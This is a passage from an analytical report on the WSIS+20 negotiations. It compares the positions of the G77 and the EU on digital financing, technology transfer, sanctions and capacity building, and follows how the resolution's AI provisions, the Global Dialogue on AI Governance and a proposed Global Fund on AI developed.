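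Lenders expect repayment, though, which limits what they can fund. APC points out that the debt burden of many poor countries has reached crisis levels, and that large investment projects have failed to provide meaningful connectivity in thinly populated, low-income areas. A network in a remote village or a training programme for teachers often cannot earn enough to repay a loan, whereas a mobile network in a growing city can. Existing lenders could probably do much more than they do now, but the least connected places are likely to need grants as well, and the resolution does not specify who should provide them.

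### What the task force has done

At the February meeting, UNGIS described the task force as a response "to a G77 request" and asked it to identify gaps in digital finance and make recommendations. UNGIS invited agencies to volunteer and to name experts in the subject. Five months later, the WSIS Forum session addressed its findings to the task force "as it starts its work".

By early December 2026, UNGIS listed 29 members from 24 organisations on the task force's website, but no meetings or findings. Most of the organisations are UN agencies. The World Bank is the only lender, and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy states, also takes part. Five of the 29 members list finance, financial management or trust funds among their areas of expertise. That may understate the group's knowledge of finance. ITU's Lauren Bieniek, for example, works on finance for connecting schools but lists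 her expertise as "digital economy". Still, the task force looks better equipped to describe the problem than to design a financial mechanism.

It also falls short of the condition APC set before the negotiations narrowed the group, which was that to work, it "must be genuinely multistakeholder and multidisciplinary". Some people in developing countries also wanted this. IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026) quotes a side-event speaker who described South Africa's removal of a luxury duty on smartphones and then backed a task force that would work with all stakeholders. In July 2026, four civil society organisations held a session on how to include the communities most affected by financing gaps in the discussion, according to ITU's *Whose Wallet, Whose Future?* (2026).

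UNGIS may offer them a way to participate. In February ITU proposed a consultation group of governments, companies, academics and civil society, and UNGIS (2026) included both the group and the task force in its activities for 2026–2027. But members wanted to keep the group "light and informal", and it has no say in how UNGIS runs its work. The task force's report is due at the CSTD's thirtieth session, in 2027.

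### Technology transfer

"Transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms" means that the owner of a technology must accept the conditions on which others get it. The zero draft used the phrase in paragraphs 60 and 72. In paragraph 60, the G77 proposed replacing it with a demand for concessional, preferential terms, which would give developing countries technology at lower prices or on easier conditions than other buyers get. The co-facilitators did not adopt the change in any later draft, and "mutually agreed terms" remains in paragraphs 51 and 62 of the resolution.

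The G77 weakened its own case by leaving the old phrase unchanged in paragraph 72 and by including "technology transfer on mutually agreed terms" in its paragraph 71sexies, in a passage copied from the Geneva Plan of Action. Supporters of the phrase could point out that the G77 was still proposing it.

The G77 has a point that a promise to encourage technology transfer on mutually agreed terms adds little, since companies already sell and license technology this way. But private companies own much of the technology in question, so governments can promise it at a discount only if they override the owners' rights or somebody pays the difference. The dispute over technology is therefore also about financing.

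Late in the talks, the text shifted slightly in favour of intellectual property owners. Revision 2 called for legal frameworks that "protect consumer rights". Revision 3 changed this to "protect consumer and intellectual property rights", and the new wording remained in paragraph 49 of the resolution.

The G77 also objected to states that restrict access to technology. In its paragraph 7ter, it demanded that states with a dominant position in digital technology stop using it for the "containment and suppression" of other countries' development. This probably refers to American export controls, which matter most to China. The resolution contains no comparable demand.

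### Capacity building

Capacity building caused less conflict because both blocs wanted it. The EU's roadmaps would have covered it as a subject common to all the Action Lines. In paragraph 59 of the resolution, governments recognise "the need to scale up international cooperation and financing" for digital skills in developing countries. That phrase was already in the zero draft. Paragraph 60 adds policy and technical expertise, including training for civil servants and judges. A separate paragraph covers training officials in AI.

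The G77 wanted governments to say more about why countries lack capacity. It named weak institutions and tight public budgets, and its paragraph 57bis describes how developing countries lose the benefits of training when skilled professionals leave. This is a difficulty for any training programme, since better skills also make it easier to find work abroad. The G77 proposed incentives for these professionals to stay, along with better research and job opportunities. The resolution includes general language about nurturing talent but does not mention emigration.

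### Sanctions

The G77 addressed unilateral coercive measures in at least four new paragraphs of its markup. Paragraphs 7ter and 14bis call for an end to unilateral economic sanctions against developing countries. Paragraph 59bis uses milder wording copied from the Geneva Declaration, which urges states to refrain from "any unilateral measure not in accordance with international law" that impedes development and harms people's well-being.

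The co-facilitators chose the milder version. Revision 1 repeated the Geneva wording almost exactly, and that wording remained through Revision 3. Revision 4 narrowed "any unilateral measure" to "unilateral economic measures", removed the reference to people's well-being, and added "particularly in developing countries". The resulting paragraph 52 resembles another G77 proposal, 35bis, which also named financial and trade measures.

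The paragraph does little to constrain states that impose sanctions, because the EU and the United States regard their sanctions as lawful and can say that a ban on unlawful measures does not apply to them. Still, the G77 restored a principle that the zero draft had left out, and its members can cite it again in later negotiations.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The G77 failed to restore the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which comes from the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. The group's markup places it among the paragraphs on the environmental effects of digital technology, where it would have supported the neighbouring request for low-interest funds to address environmental challenges. It would not have created a general duty to pay for digital development, though the G77 might later have argued that it did.

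The G77 regretted the omission, but India's warning of "a dangerous precedent" seems somewhat too strong. The G77 had taken its sentence from the Sevilla Commitment, the financing for development agreement that the Assembly adopted in August 2025, and the resolution's preamble recalls that agreement. The G77 can therefore still cite the principle as recent agreed language. But governments that oppose the principle can now reply that the G77 accepted a text on digital development without it.

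## Artificial intelligence

In August 2025, shortly before the co-facilitators published the zero draft on 29 August, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) in resolution 79/325. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a platform where governments and others "discuss international cooperation" and "share best practices" (United Nations, 2026). Neither body can make binding rules.

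The negotiators had to decide whether WSIS should add anything to existing work on AI. The G77 wanted money, technology and training for countries with little AI capacity. The EU wanted to leave AI to the Global Digital Compact's bodies and the UN agencies that already work on it.

### The EU and technological neutrality

The Elements Paper treated AI as a separate theme and invited proposals for new institutions. In its submission of 25 July, the EU objected that this "potentially contradicts" the technological neutrality of the Action Lines, the principle that governments should not rewrite or add to them for a particular technology. The EU regarded AI as a cross-cutting matter, so an agency that leads work on digital skills, for instance, would cover AI skills as part of that work.

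The principle of technological neutrality has worked reasonably well so far. Governments wrote the Action Lines in 2003, before smartphones and most social media, and have applied them to both. But the G77's additions to the AI section did not include a new Action Line, so the principle was not a reason to reject them. The EU's other objection, to "new (UN) institutional arrangements outside the existing frameworks", was more relevant because it could apply to a new fund.

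The EU also asked the co-facilitators to deal with disinformation separately from AI, since the problem is older than generative AI. The G77 instead proposed changing the section's heading to "Artificial intelligence and information integrity". The co-facilitators kept the shorter heading and left disinformation in the human rights section.

### How much the AI Act explains

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most uses alone. The law takes effect in stages, and the first bans already applied when the EU wrote its submission. The EU may have wanted to protect this law from competing UN rules.

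The EU's statements during the review offer little support for this. The July submission bases its arguments on WSIS and GDC texts, and its passages on AI do not mention the Act. On 29 July, the European Union (2025) spoke mainly about the Internet Governance Forum and did not mention AI. In October, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) mentioned AI only in connection with climate action and referred to the EU's "digital policy framework" without naming any law. It also warned that "We cannot afford parallel processes". In its December analysis, Global Partners Digital described the EU's concerns as technological neutrality and coherence with the GDC, and did not mention the Act.

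The Act may still have influenced the EU, since a bloc with detailed rules of its own gains less from UN rules and loses more if the two conflict. But this is an inference, and it explains only part of the EU's position. The G77 mostly asked for money, technology and training, which would not have conflicted with the Act. The EU also evidently has no general objection to singling AI out, since the Act is a law about one technology. A simpler explanation is that the EU wanted to avoid new UN bodies and costs, which also shaped its proposals on roadmaps and the IGF.

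### What the G77 added

In its markup, the G77 added six paragraphs to the AI section. Two of them, 97bis and 97ter, largely repeat the GDC. The other four contain the group's own requests.

In paragraph 97quater, the Group of 77 welcomed the Secretary-General's report on financing AI capacity building as "an important step toward establishing a Global Fund on AI". Governments would have accepted that there should be a fund, though the text would not have created one.

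Paragraph 102bis encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer more technology transfer, joint research laboratories and training centres. The laboratories would be voluntary, and technology would be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase the group was trying to remove elsewhere. The words "in a position to do so" probably refer mainly to China.

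China may also have drafted paragraph 102ter, which promotes "AI Plus", the name of a Chinese government programme for spreading AI through the economy. The paragraph calls on states to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which probably refers to export controls on advanced chips. In paragraph 102quater, the group asked for AI that suits local cultures and for its benefits to be shared equally.

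Paragraph 102 of the clean zero draft already included the phrase "balanced geographic representation" for the scientific panel, and the G77 kept it. The group changed the paragraph by adding the Dialogue's official mandate, which includes closing digital divides "between and within countries".

The co-facilitators had also proposed a research programme and a fellowship for government officials, in paragraphs 100 and 101. The G77 left both paragraphs unchanged, including the condition that the UN pay for the work "within existing resources".

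The AI section of the resolution includes none of the six new paragraphs. Revision 1 noted the Secretary-General's financing report but not the fund, and dropped the phrase about geographic representation. Revision 2 also dropped the reference to the report.

### What happened to the fellowship

The research programme and the fellowship survived, but in a different form.

| Text | Who should act | Research | Training for officials | Money |
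|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 100 and 101 | Secretary-General | A programme | A fellowship | Existing resources |
| Revision 1, 83 and 84 | Secretary-General | A programme that also supports the scientific panel | A fellowship | Existing resources |
| Revision 2, 85 and 86 | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | A fellowship | A fellowship | Existing resources |
| Revision 3, 86 | Action Line agencies and the working group | A fellowship, as a way to fill gaps | "Targeted capacity building", as a way to fill gaps | Existing mandates and resources |
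| Revision 4 and resolution, 86 | The working group, consulting the Action Line agencies | Programmes, as a way to fill gaps | A fellowship, as a way to fill gaps | No condition |

The working group has existed since 2020 and has more than 50 UN bodies as members, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. In Revision 2 (2025), governments asked it to create two fellowships. Revision 3 replaced this task with a survey as a compromise. The agencies would map the UN's existing training and look for gaps before filling them. CADE reports that some members considered the fellowship and research programmes important, while others feared they would duplicate existing work.

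Under the final wording, the working group should address "potential gaps", "inter alia, through establishing" a fellowship and research programmes. Supporters can read this as an instruction to set them up. Sceptics can answer that the group needs to do so only if it finds a gap, and that "inter alia" allows other remedies.

Revision 4 restored the fellowship for officials, which Revision 3 had reduced to "targeted capacity building", and removed the condition about existing resources, which had restricted new funding. Both changes helped the G77, but removing the condition did not provide any new money. The Secretariat's cost estimate for the resolution left only about $160,000 for everything except the IGF. Agencies such as ITU and UNESCO could use their own budgets, but paragraph 86 does not require them to.

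### Access to models, data and compute

Building or adapting an AI system takes a model, training data and compute (the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips). In paragraph 85 of the resolution, governments encourage international partnerships that would give more people access to open AI models and systems and to "open training data and compute".

These words first appeared in Revision 2. CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* identifies them as the exact language of the GDC, so what looks like a concession to the G77 repeats an offer governments made in 2024. Compute is also the hardest part of the offer to deliver, because chips and electricity cost money each time someone uses them, whereas anyone can copy a published model or dataset at little cost. Paragraph 85 does not specify who should pay. Revision 1 had at least promised to draw on the resources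 of UN "funding agencies", but Revision 2 dropped that reference when it adopted the GDC wording.

The wording of the neighbouring paragraphs became weaker late in the talks. Through Revision 3, governments would "reaffirm the approach" to AI governance in the GDC. In Revision 4 and paragraph 84 of the resolution, they only "note the approaches". The plural suggests that the GDC contains several approaches rather than one agreed policy. This was a loss for the EU, which had wanted the GDC to be the common basis for AI. The United States, which opposed references to the GDC, probably caused the change, but no public record confirms this.

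Governments also went from welcoming the scientific panel to noting it, though paragraph 87 still welcomes the Dialogue. The paragraph seems hastily worded. The zero draft had welcomed "the work that is underway to establish" the panel, and the G77 wanted to welcome "the establishment" of it, since the panel already existed on paper. Revision 2 combined the two versions and nobody corrected the result, so governments note the establishment of the work to establish the panel. This makes no practical difference, because resolution 79/325 governs the panel.

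### What the blocs said in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The G77 had asked in April for travel support so that developing countries could attend.

In Geneva the EU did discuss its own law. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes "uniform risk-based AI rules" that intervene only "where the risk is too high or unacceptable", and offers to share the EU's experience with them. The EU also spoke at length about harm to children and called for the scientific panel to work free of outside pressure. Discussing its law in Geneva was consistent with its 2025 position that AI governance belonged in the GDC's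 bodies and not in WSIS.

The G77, represented by Uruguay, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Citing the panel's preliminary report, it noted that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. The group asked for capacity building that goes beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthens universities, research centres and regulators. It also wanted governments to put the Secretary-General's voluntary financing options into practice. It did not mention a Global Fund by name, a softer position than the one in its markup.

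The EU mentioned no fund either. It described plans to turn Europe's public supercomputers into "AI Factories" and build "a sovereign AI ecosystem", but did not offer other countries any of this capacity. The EU evidently thinks access to compute justifies large public investment at home, which makes it harder to argue that poorer countries mainly need better coordination.

The co-chairs' summary includes much of the G77's case. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence". Under one of them, it calls sustained investment and access to technology "essential", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Like paragraph 85, the summary does not specify who must provide them. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

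### The map and the missing fellowship

Paragraph 86 asked the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to report to the Geneva meeting. The group has published its map as a web page, which cites the paragraph and lists current and upcoming programmes. Some application deadlines on the page fall in late July 2026, so it was probably online around the time of the Dialogue.

The long list includes UNESCO's training of judges and other court staff in more than 165 countries and its six-month programme for officials from Africa and small island states. Another listed project, which began in 2023, well before the review, taught Mongolian police to use AI tools to investigate human trafficking.

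The page lists several fellowships but does not present any of them as a result of paragraph 86. The closest match is a funded "Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector Fellowship", which covers course fees for public officials. The page also has no analysis of the gaps that the fellowship was supposed to fill. The working group has thus completed the first step of its task but has not shown publicly that it has taken the others. It could reasonably argue that existing fellowships already do what governments asked for. That argument would support the countries that feared duplication, but it would also mean that the G77 had gained only a catalogue.

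### Where the proposed fund stands

The idea of a Global Fund on AI comes from a UN advisory body on AI. In the GDC, governments asked the Secretary-General to take it into account and propose "innovative voluntary financing options", as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. António Guterres did so in 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, his options include:

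- contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges
- bonds that let the UN spend future donor pledges early
- debt forgiveness for countries that commit to AI capacity building
- joint financing by the fund and development banks, with grants that depend on results

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said "Our target is $3 billion," which he put at less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). The sum is almost as large as the UN's entire regular budget for 2026, so the UN could not find it within existing resources.

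Around the time of the Geneva meeting, Guterres was still promising recommendations on the fund "soon", according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. The network may be easier to start than the fund, because countries can offer centres they already run. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will probably have to find the donors.

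### Avoiding duplication or securing resources

The EU has a good argument against new institutions. More than 50 UN bodies already belong to the working group, and its map shows how many courses they run. Each additional process burdens countries with small delegations most, as the G77's request for travel support illustrates. Even the G77 said in Geneva that "significant expertise already exists" in the UN system and that the difficulty is connecting it with what countries need.

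The duplication argument is weaker against a fund, because the UN has no fund of this kind. Most entries on the working group's map are courses, fellowships, guides and research networks. These can teach an official to assess an AI system, but a university that wants to train a model in a local language also needs chips. *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), by the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, warns that these countries may become dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data.

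Money would not fully solve this problem. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres mentioned "computing credits" as one form of support. If large technology companies supplied the credits, recipients could become even more dependent on those companies' data centres. A fund also cannot buy advanced chips for a country if the exporting state refuses to license the sale. The G77's request to remove technology barriers addressed that problem, but it had even less chance of success than the fund because the United States would have had to agree.
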